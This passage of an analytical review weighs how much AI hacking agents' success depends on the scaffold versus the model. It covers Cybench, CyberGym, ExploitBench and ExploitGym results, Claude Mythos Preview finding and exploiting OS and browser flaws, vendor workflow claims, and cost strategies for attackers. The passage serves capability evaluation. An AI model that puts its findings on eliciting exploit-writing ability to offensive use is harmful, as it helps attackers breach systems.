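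Different scaffolds could still plausibly lead a model to different solutions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 got answers by looking at an image of a chart 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. A change that large could easily affect which tasks a model solves. The researchers would have needed to run each scaffold repeatedly to show that this happened on Cybench.

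### Two extra solves with a shared board

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran the four scaffolds at the same time, each against its own copy of the target. The run ended for all four as soon as one found the flag. In one version the scaffolds couldn't communicate, while in the other they could post findings and read each other's in a shared file, which the paper calls a blackboard.

| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Hours | Cost |
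|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 15 | 18.4 | $1,713 |
| Four scaffolds, one after another | 17 | 91.5 | $8,841 |
| Four in parallel, no communication | 17 | 24.0 | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, shared board | 19 | 20.2 | $5,480 |

At the start of a task, the software that passed messages to the model sent it an instruction to use the board. In some scaffolds, it repeated the instruction every eight requests. The reminders stopped halfway through the time limit so that they wouldn't interrupt the rest of the work. Codex did most of the writing and GCAI did most of the reading. CAI had ignored the instructions, so the researchers stopped sending them to it, and it never read or wrote anything.

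A difference of two solves between single runs is weak evidence that sharing helped. The separate runs and the parallel runs without communication both reached 17 solves, but the parallel runs solved one task that every separate run had missed and missed one that Codex had solved alone. Chance can therefore change individual results even when nothing is shared.

The paper's account of the gain is also inconsistent. It lists five tasks that only the board version solved and one that only the version without communication solved, which would give the board version 21 solves instead of the reported 19. Even if those counts were correct, an exact paired test would give *p* = 0.22.

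CAI solved three of the five gained tasks without ever using the board, so the board can't explain those solves. Without them the total would have been 16, unless another scaffold had found the flag later in the run. CAI solved two of the three in under five minutes, although their time limits were two hours or more and no scaffold had solved them in the separate runs. Checking, as Milner and colleagues did, whether a working attack came before the flag would help explain these solves.

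Sharing could have helped with the other two additional tasks, which Codex solved after 43 minutes and Claude Code after 51. But the researchers seem to have adjusted the board in response to how the scaffolds behaved, and they write in their conclusion that it beat the combined total of 17 "for the first time". If that means earlier versions had failed on the same tasks, reporting the successful one overstates the benefit. They also write that early trials of other ways to coordinate the scaffolds produced little real cooperation.

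### Repeating one scaffold for the same money

The paper compares the board with Claude Code, which cost about the same and took longer. The board compares less well with Codex, which also solved 15 tasks and cost less than a third as much. Running Codex three times on all 33 tasks would have cost $341 less than the $5,480 spent on the board.

Nobody has published those three runs, so we can only estimate their result. In Dhakal and colleagues' test, a second pass raised the number of challenges Codex had solved at least once from 70 to 81. The same proportional gain here would take Codex from 15 tasks to about 17 for $3,426, matching four scaffolds that cost $8,841 when run one after another. A third pass might add another task.

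An earlier Alias test suggests a smaller gain. With three attempts per task, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 tasks, but the paper doesn't name the scaffold, and spending was capped at $40 per task. Repeated runs of Codex might therefore solve 16 to 18 tasks. The board solved 19, but a single run can't establish a lead of one to three tasks. A fair test would compare the board, the four scaffolds without communication, and repeated Codex attempts, running each setup several times at equal cost.

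Most of the money in these set-ups goes to tasks that are never solved. In the parallel runs without communication, solved tasks took an average of 5.7 minutes and unsolved ones 83.8, so the 16 unsolved tasks used about 93% of the time. An attacker who gave up sooner could save most of the cost and still solve nearly as many tasks.

### A model chosen below the frontier

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a model of middling ability because they reasoned that a frontier model would solve nearly all the easier tasks and hide the differences between scaffolds. A middling model makes these differences easier to detect, but their size can't be assumed to hold for stronger models. The researchers accept that the differences may shrink with frontier models, though they expect the choice of scaffold to matter more again on harder tests.

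An attacker who can choose the model would do better on these tasks by switching to a stronger one than by combining scaffolds. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs in a simple ReAct scaffold, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, so one pass through 33 tasks costs at most about $69. The two studies used slightly different sets of tasks, but that can't account for the gap between 94% and the board's 58%. Alias's results matter more to someone who has to keep the model on their own machines, which is one of the company's reasons for using alias2-mini.

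Alias also has a commercial interest in the results, since it makes CAI, GCAI, the model and the software that combines the scaffolds. CAI came last, which suggests that the company didn't bias the individual scores towards its own product. The claim that users need a combination of scaffolds would help Alias most, but it has the weakest support. The ranking might also change with other models, since Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex to work with their own.

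### Cybench's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues had compared four scaffolds when they released Cybench in 2024. They started from a shell agent that wrote its reflections, plan and reasoning before each command. One variant wrote only the command, one had a terminal that could run interactive programs, and one added web search. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 40, counting the best of three attempts.

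| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Shell with written reasoning | 7 | 7 |
| Commands only | 6 | 5 |
| Interactive terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved two more tasks with its best scaffold than with its worst, and GPT-4o solved three more. GPT-4o had also gained two tasks in the first scaffold when it was given three attempts instead of one. No scaffold enabled either model to solve a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

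The interactive terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet more when the researchers split each task into guiding questions. With those questions, the model solved 11 tasks in the terminal and 7 in the ordinary shell. One of the 11 had taken people just over two hours. The terminal may be most useful once the model knows what to try, though a difference of four tasks in one experiment is too small to be sure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra tools give a model more options but also complicate its choices.

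### Four scaffolds on CyberGym

A larger test found little difference between scaffolds in overall success. For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Using GPT-4.1, they compared two general coding agents, OpenHands and Codex, with two built for CTF tasks, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. They set the limits so that each agent cost about $2 per task, so the budgets were much closer than in the Alias study. They also removed EnIGMA's demonstrations, the part that had contributed most in its own ablation.

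All four agents had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best single result. On Cybench, combining four scaffolds had raised the best score by only two tasks, from 15 to 17. Wang and colleagues take the small overlap in solved tasks to mean that the agents have complementary abilities. They also saw the agents behave differently. For example, OpenHands chained shell commands, while the CTF agents relied more on Python scripts.

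Repetition could explain much of this increase as well. The best agent solved 9.4% of the tasks, so four runs of it would solve between 9.4%, if every run solved the same tasks, and about 33%, if all tasks were equally hard. The combined 18.4% falls within that range, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with repeated runs of the best agent.

Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the test for UK AISI's Inspect software, reports that the same model, GPT-4.1, solved 11.6% of the 1,507 tasks in a May 2026 rerun. The limit on turns was meant to match the original, but the agent had no internet access and started with some security tools installed. The 2.2-point gain is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

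Changing the model had a larger effect. In OpenHands, without extended reasoning, scores ranged from 2.0% or less for models specialised in software engineering to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Turning up GPT-5's reasoning raised its score on a sample of 300 tasks from 7.7% to 22.0% with the same scaffold and turn limit, though it could use more tokens. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. The scaffold may also have changed by then, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the model.

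## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim that a good workflow can replace it

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to partners who would use it to secure important software. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Several security companies argue that other models can do much of this work in a well-designed scaffold. Each side has a commercial interest in its position. Anthropic sells access to its models, while Hadrian, AISLE and XBOW sell security services that run on models from other companies.

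### A simple scaffold and a large search

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's researchers searched for flaws:

1. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting flaws.
3. A separate copy of Claude Code starts on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. Its prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security flaw.
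4. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and either writes a report with a demonstration or concludes that there is no flaw.
5. Another Mythos Preview agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

This scaffold has no specialist agents and no tools built for security work, whereas Project Naptime's designers had to wrap a debugger so that their models could use it. But Claude Code is itself a well-developed scaffold, and AddressSanitizer let the agents confirm memory errors automatically.

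The search also relied on many runs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

On FreeBSD, another operating system, the researchers added little more than a request to write exploits. After several hours, Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw and written an exploit that gives an outsider full control of a file server. A separate company had already shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit this flaw with human guidance, so in this case a person could supply what the weaker model lacked. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans didn't produce a working exploit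 for any of them.

Outsiders couldn't check most of the findings in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic kept the rest confidential.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same exploit tasks

The best evidence that the model itself matters comes from tests that gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same task. One test asked them to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview had, so its success rate is unknown. Even with ten times as many attempts as Opus 4.6, its rate would be about nine times as high. The target lacked Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone wouldn't have been enough against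 an ordinary browser.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two newer benchmarks from university researchers. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and gives each model 300 turns in the same scaffold. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software and a two-hour limit. Both Claude models ran in Claude Code on this benchmark.

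| Test | What the model received | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | flaws already found | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits, attempts not stated |
| ExploitBench | the vulnerable program and the patch | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | a description and an input that triggers the flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, though ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. The differences are far too large to be due to chance.

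In ExploitBench's shared scaffold, only Mythos Preview managed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, and it did so for 21. One other model managed it for two flaws, but only in a proprietary scaffold. Changing that model's scaffold therefore helped much less than switching to Mythos Preview. The comparison isn't exact, because the proprietary scaffold may have had a different budget.

All three tests supplied the flaw, so they measure exploitation rather than discovery. In another of Anthropic's tests, which required some searching, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, if its counts for the two don't overlap, and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the top tier, which means complete control of the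 program, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. Mythos Preview's lead therefore seems much smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

### The case for the workflow

OpenHack, a free scaffold from the Dutch company Hadrian, runs inside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* describes a workflow in which some agents first map the places where an attacker could reach an application. A router turns these into specific scenarios and sends each to one of 12 kinds of specialist, which tries to prove or reject it. A separate agent then decides which verified flaws to report. A person approves each move to the next stage.

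Hadrian's chief executive, Rogier Fischer, says the results prove that "security teams don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities". According to an opinion piece in Techzine, the company says it found hundreds of issues within hours.

Fischer's statement is probably true, and Anthropic wouldn't dispute it. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. But finding some critical flaws doesn't mean finding as many as Mythos Preview would in the same software. Hadrian could test this by running OpenHack with an ordinary model and Anthropic's simple scaffold with Mythos Preview on the same applications, at equal cost. Running each model in the other scaffold too would separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Because a person approves each stage, the test would also have to control for human help.

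AISLE's founder, Fort, makes a broader argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He divides the work into scanning a codebase, recognising a flaw, checking it, fixing it and sometimes exploiting it. He argues that only some of these jobs need a frontier model, and that the scaffold and the expertise built into it matter more than the model. Fort gave eight cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and all eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE then built a scanner and ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel.

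In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) argue that XBOW's platform brought out abilities in GPT-5 that OpenAI's own tests had missed. They made this claim before Mythos Preview existed.

The table puts the same four questions to each test.

| Test | Did it search a whole codebase or website? | Did it count false alarms? | Did it require a working exploit? | Did Mythos Preview and another model share a scaffold? |
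|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | no, the model received the flaw | not relevant | yes | yes |
| OpenHack | yes | press reports give no count | agents verify each flaw | no |
| AISLE's function test | no, one function | later, on the patched function | no | no |
| AISLE's kernel scan | yes, but not for Mythos Preview's flaw | in part | no | no |
| XBOW's GPT-5 test | yes, whole websites | for some kinds of flaw | yes | no, it compared GPT-5 with older models |

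### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on AISLE's function test. After a reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the models still flagged the patched function as vulnerable, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the vulnerable function in all 18 runs but also flagged the patched one in 12 of 18, and only one model was right about both versions every time.

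False alarms matter much more in a search, because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a share π of functions contain a flaw, and a model flags flawed functions with probability *s* and sound ones with probability *f*. The share of its alarms that are real is then

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

If one function in 10,000 is flawed and the model never misses it, a false-alarm rate of two-thirds means that only about one alarm in 6,700 is real. Even at a rate of 1%, only about one in 100 is. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code than on the patched function, which closely resembles a vulnerable one. But a false-alarm rate that looks excellent on a single function can still make a search through thousands of functions useless.

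Choosing the passage for the models also made the vulnerability easier to find. Fort told them that the function handled data from the network and that the incoming packet set the length of the copied data. A model searching the kernel would have had to trace this through other code. Commenters on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared narrowing the search this way to replacing a needle in a haystack with a needle and a single straw.

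The models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, even when given the code that contained it. Only one of the eight identified the whole chain of errors, and another labeled the code secure. Fort takes this as evidence that no model is best at everything. But someone searching for an unknown flaw can't tell in advance which model to believe, and running all eight would combine their false alarms.

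Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. He argues that a good scaffold would isolate the right code and that a checking stage would remove false alarms. Anthropic's scaffold also directs each agent to one file, so Mythos Preview had help searching too. But its agents could read the rest of the project and run the program to check suspected flaws.

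### Small models on a whole kernel

AISLE's scanner is a better test of Fort's argument. Fort's *System Over Model* describes its three stages. A model writes a short briefing on each file, a second call searches the file for flaws, and several rounds of review then try to reject each finding. The scanner can search the project's text but can't run code.

AISLE scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files in ten hours with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and the researchers examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. A maintainer confirmed one as a real bug, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. The model fees for this scan, an OpenBSD scan and all the tests came to less than $100. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown bugs without anyone choosing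 the passage of code for it, although Fort doesn't say how many of the top findings were false.

In a separate test, AISLE gave the scanner the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. Three models were in both this test and the earlier one, so comparing their results gives some idea of what the scaffold added.

| Three models, three runs each | Flagged the vulnerable code | Flagged the patched code |
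|---|---|---|
| One function, single prompt | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, AISLE's scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner raised fewer false alarms but also missed the flaw more often. The input changed along with the scaffold, and nine runs are very few. The patched-code result counts only alarms about this flaw, so it doesn't show how many other false alarms the file produced.

Fort argues that the file test predicts the result of a full scan because the scanner treats every file independently. That is true of the first detection, but in a full scan the finding would also have had to rank among the 30 to 40, out of hundreds, that people examined.

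In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open models on the roughly 50 files around the same flaw. Neither run reported the flaw. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check. GPT-OSS-20B found the flaw, but the finding was lost when the review rounds disagreed. Gemma's run reported 30 other findings, of which 29 were false and one was a real but unrelated bug.

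The misses were partly due to chance. When clearbluejar repeated Gemma's scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews. Repetition can therefore recover a missed flaw, but each full scan also adds false alarms.

Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 21 to 4, so the scaffold clearly reduced the number of reports a person has to read. When clearbluejar supplied a report of the FreeBSD flaw, the new stage kept it in all five trials. But the original 30 findings hadn't included that report, so neither full run carried the flaw from the unsorted files to the final list. Clearbluejar also knew which flaw the new stage had to keep, and teaches a paid course on building such scaffolds.

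AISLE later compared results in public records. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says a university ranking of AI-discovered flaws puts the company first in three of eight categories, ahead of Anthropic. This supports AISLE's claim to find real flaws, but the ranking also depends on how much each organisation spent searching and how many of its findings remain confidential.

### XBOW's own tests favour the stronger model

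XBOW's 2025 evidence for its scaffold shows the effect of switching to GPT-5 rather than the benefit of the scaffold itself. When de Moor and Ziegler replaced a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini with GPT-5 in the same agent, its success rate on the company's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On live websites, one run with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws the earlier models had found, while one run with the earlier models found 23% of the flaws GPT-5 had found.

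The argument for the scaffold rests on a different comparison. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was no better at hacking than its predecessor o3, whereas XBOW had little success with o3 and a lot with GPT-5. XBOW's scaffold may reveal a difference that OpenAI's tests missed, but the two companies also used different tasks, which could explain the disagreement. To measure what its scaffold adds, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 on its own benchmark with a plain scaffold.

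XBOW later compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 in its own system, where a success required a validated exploit within 80 actions (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*). Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws, or 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. The specialised scaffold therefore didn't remove the stronger model's advantage.

The access the scaffold gave the model also mattered. Taking away the running website reduced success more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Mythos Preview coped better than the other models without the website, but it still did much worse than it did with it.

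At equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview wasn't the best choice. Ziegler found that a cheaper model given more time could achieve higher accuracy for less money, and suggests that running GPT-5.5 for as long as necessary is often the better option. XBOW sells a platform that includes GPT-5.5, and its *The Most Efficient Vulnerability Discovery Model We’ve Ever Tested* (2026) promotes the model as a rival to Mythos Preview. Even if the cost comparison is right, it doesn't show that a better workflow can replace Mythos Preview, because it substitutes another frontier model and runs it for longer.

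### An independent review and reports from users

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Some of the scores came from AI developers, and the tests used different scaffolds, so the estimate doesn't measure the models alone. But the jump in exploitation is consistent with results from tests that ran the models in the same scaffold.

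Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to its partners, so much of the increase could come from extra searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. This suggests earlier tools had found most of what Mythos Preview could find, though curl may also have had few flaws left.

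Mozilla's results look much better for Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, a scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview identified 271 in a later version. These totals don't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the scaffold or the amount of searching. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models, and PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Mozilla's scaffold made the work possible.

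Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains* reports that earlier models had found similar individual bugs but often failed to combine them into a working attack. Mythos Preview was better at combining them and made fewer speculative reports. Cloudflare still found that a single agent wasn't enough, and built a multi-stage scaffold that runs up to 50 agents in parallel.

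## Whether the scaffold's contribution shrinks as models improve

Some of the earlier cases suggest that models come to need their scaffolds less. On the simulated Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 3.5 got nowhere without Incalmo, while Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded with only a shell. Other cases point the opposite way. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime's tools, which helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal. Three hypotheses could explain results like these, and each makes a different prediction:

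- Absorption: models learn to do what scaffolds used to do for them, such as planning and recovering from errors. The uplift from a given scaffold should then fall with each generation of models, even on tasks that the newer models still often fail.
- Complementarity: only a capable model can make good use of an elaborate scaffold, because it has to delegate sensibly, choose among tools and interpret reports. Uplift should then grow as models improve.
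- Displacement: uplift disappears on old tasks and reappears on harder ones. On any one set of tasks, uplift should rise and then fall as models improve, and on harder tasks the peak should come with stronger models.

All three could be partly true. A model might no longer need a planner for a short CTF task but still need one to keep track of forty machines. If absorption dominates, tests for dangerous abilities that use a plain scaffold will underestimate each new model by less. If complementarity or displacement dominates, the elicitation gap will persist on the hard tasks that matter most.

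### How saturation can look like absorption

Suppose a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by the same factor *r* for every model. A model that succeeds with probability *p* in the simple scaffold then gains

uplift = (*r* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

If a scaffold multiplies a model's odds of success by *r*, the gain in score is close to zero when the starting score *p* is near 0 or near 1, and largest when *p* = 1/(1 + √*r*). With *r* = 4, the gain peaks at a starting score of one in three.

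| Simple scaffold | Better scaffold | Uplift in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 | 6% |
| 10% | 31% | 21 | 23% |
| 33% | 67% | 33 | 50% |
| 60% | 86% | 26 | 64% |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 73% |
| 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 | 75% |

The scaffold has the same effect on the odds of success in every row, but a researcher's conclusion would depend on which models they tested. If they tested only the three strongest, they would see uplift almost vanish and might conclude that models had absorbed the scaffold's work. The three weakest would give evidence of complementarity, and the whole table looks like displacement. To support absorption, a study has to show that the scaffold's effect on the odds also falls, ideally on tasks that both models solve about half the time.

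Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) hit this ceiling in *Big Enough to Break Out* when they compared two generations of PentestGPT. The older system used the open model Kimi K2.5 and needed a person to type in its commands, while the newer one used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran on its own. The newer system solved all three practice machines. The older one solved one and completed about half the steps on the other two. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

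The researchers then gave each system an extra memory of the places it had already explored, and neither did better. The newer system had already solved every machine, so it couldn't solve more. The older system had room to improve, but the extra memory nearly tripled its reasoning time per step without helping it finish. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues could review, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a concrete attack. These results therefore don't show that a stronger model needs less memory.

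Dos Santos's test of NeuroSploit has the same ceiling effect. Every model came within four points of full coverage with the scaffold, so the models that had higher coverage without it were bound to gain less.

Deng, Liu and colleagues' comparison of five scaffolds is more useful here because even the best solved only 49% of the XBOW challenges. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was three percentage points smaller with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and the ratio between their odds of success fell from about 1.7 to 1.4, as expected under absorption. But this is weak evidence for absorption, because three points is only about three challenges and the best scaffold had proportionally about as many fewer failures than the worst with both models (16% and 15%).

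### A preregistered test outside hacking

The most direct test of the question used GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps, but not hacking. One of the predictions Starace recorded before collecting any data was that the three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

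He ran each model three times on 139 questions in each of three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater could send the answer back. In the third, a planner without tools wrote one plan and an executor followed it. The table gives the results for the 86 harder questions.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner–executor | Gap, all attempts | Gap without API errors |
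|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

Starace concludes that the prediction failed, because Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model, at 28 points. The two structured scaffolds averaged 9 and 6 tool calls on these questions, against 22 for the ReAct agents, so more tool use doesn't explain their lead. But several problems make the 28-point gap hard to interpret.

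One problem with the 28-point gap is missing data. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 never finished, all of them runs of Claude models. Most of these failed because Anthropic's system returned an error code that the testing software couldn't handle. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. But that penalizes the scaffolds for runs in which the model hadn't given a wrong answer. Leaving the runs out probably favors the scaffolds, because the errors tended to come after the software had trimmed a long history, and long runs are more likely on hard questions. The true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

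How these errors are treated also affects the comparison with GPT-5.5. Starace's statistical model pools both difficulty levels and measures effects in odds, which partly corrects for the ceiling. With the errors excluded, the three-role scaffold multiplied Opus 4.7's odds of success by 3.3 and GPT-5.5's by 1.2. With every attempt counted, the figures are 1.5 and 1.2, and the planner–executor scaffold helped GPT-5.5 more than it helped Opus.

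The ReAct agent also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, so comparing those two isolates the design of the loop. On the harder questions, excluding API errors, Haiku did 26 points better with three roles than with the planner–executor scaffold. The difference was 4 points for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Within the Claude family, sensitivity to the loop fell steeply as models improved, as Starace had predicted. Gemini was the exception among the frontier models, doing 11 points better with the planner–executor scaffold. GPT-5.5 also did 4 points better with that scaffold, but chance could explain the difference.

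Haiku scored lower with the planner–executor scaffold than with ReAct at both levels of difficulty, so part of this sensitivity to the choice of scaffold is vulnerability to an unsuitable one. Stronger models may be better at recovering from a wrong plan, which would make the choice matter less even if no scaffold became less helpful.

Starace had planned to run the models with extended reasoning but turned it off because the cost was unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before acting may do much of the planner's work itself, so the structured scaffolds might have gained less with reasoning on. Most hacking agents built on current models would run with reasoning on. The study is good evidence that uplift doesn't always shrink with better models, but weak evidence of how large the uplift would be for a hacking agent.

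### Forecasts for Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the elicitation gap by making two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast uses only the results of 17 models run in one simple scaffold, which had a shell, Python and a file editor and was limited to 50 messages and two million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best scores on public leaderboards. Both forecasts use a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, and then use that rating to predict its test score.

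| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

Elicitation added 33 points on the coding test and 11 on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. In that case, the 11 points reflect how much effort people had put in by early 2025, not the most a scaffold could add. The fitting method may also have narrowed the gap, because the high forecast included the simple scaffold's results.

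Models reached high scores sooner than either forecast predicted. Anthropic tests its models on 35 of the 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected for Cybench. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 89% of single attempts, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in all of them. If Opus 4.5 had failed all five omitted tasks, it would have scored 78%, which still beats the January forecast. Opus 4.6 would have scored 88% under the same assumption, which is below the 90% mark. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 94% on 39 tasks in Kassianik and colleagues' ReAct scaffold, which is above 90% even if the missing task is counted as a failure.

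The low-elicitation forecast was therefore wrong by at least 23 points, about twice the predicted gap between low and high elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because their data came mostly from models that predated training for long reasoning. GPT-5.5 also achieved its score with a simple scaffold, so better models had made an elaborate one unnecessary on these tasks. Absorption and displacement both predict this, and a saturated test can't distinguish them.

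### Different models in one scaffold

Running many models in one scaffold shows how much the model contributes, but not whether the scaffold's uplift is shrinking. Cybench's leaderboard has the longest series of such scores, from runs in the CyAgent scaffold. According to TakeoverBench, a website that lists test scores by model release date, Llama 3 70B scored 5% (April 2024), GPT-4o 13% (May 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20% (February 2025). Lin and colleagues list 22.5% for o3-mini, 35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 38% for both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

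The best score in this scaffold rose by 32.5 points, or 13 tasks, between o3-mini in January 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. Moving GPT-5 from CyAgent to the far more elaborate ARTEMIS added less than three points on the same test. For single CTF tasks in 2025, eight months of model improvement raised scores much more than a better scaffold did.

The change of model probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Sonnet 4.5's 55% and Opus 4.5's 89% two months later, so the two scores shouldn't be read as a single trend in model ability. The Opus score comes from Anthropic's own set-up, on fewer tasks. CyAgent originally allowed 15 steps per task, and if the leaderboard runs kept that limit, part of the increase came from allowing more steps.

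Dhakal and colleagues also found that newer models did substantially better than older ones with the same scaffold on the XBOW web challenges. They recommend that researchers report how a plain agent performs with the same model before crediting a new architecture with a gain.

The widest comparison of models comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which many people know through press reports such as Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). The researchers, led from Fudan University, took 30 publicly known flaws that let an attacker run code on a server and put each flaw on ten servers, for a total of 300. Five of the ten ran one secure service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other five ran three. The agent received only the server's address and had to gain control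 of it.

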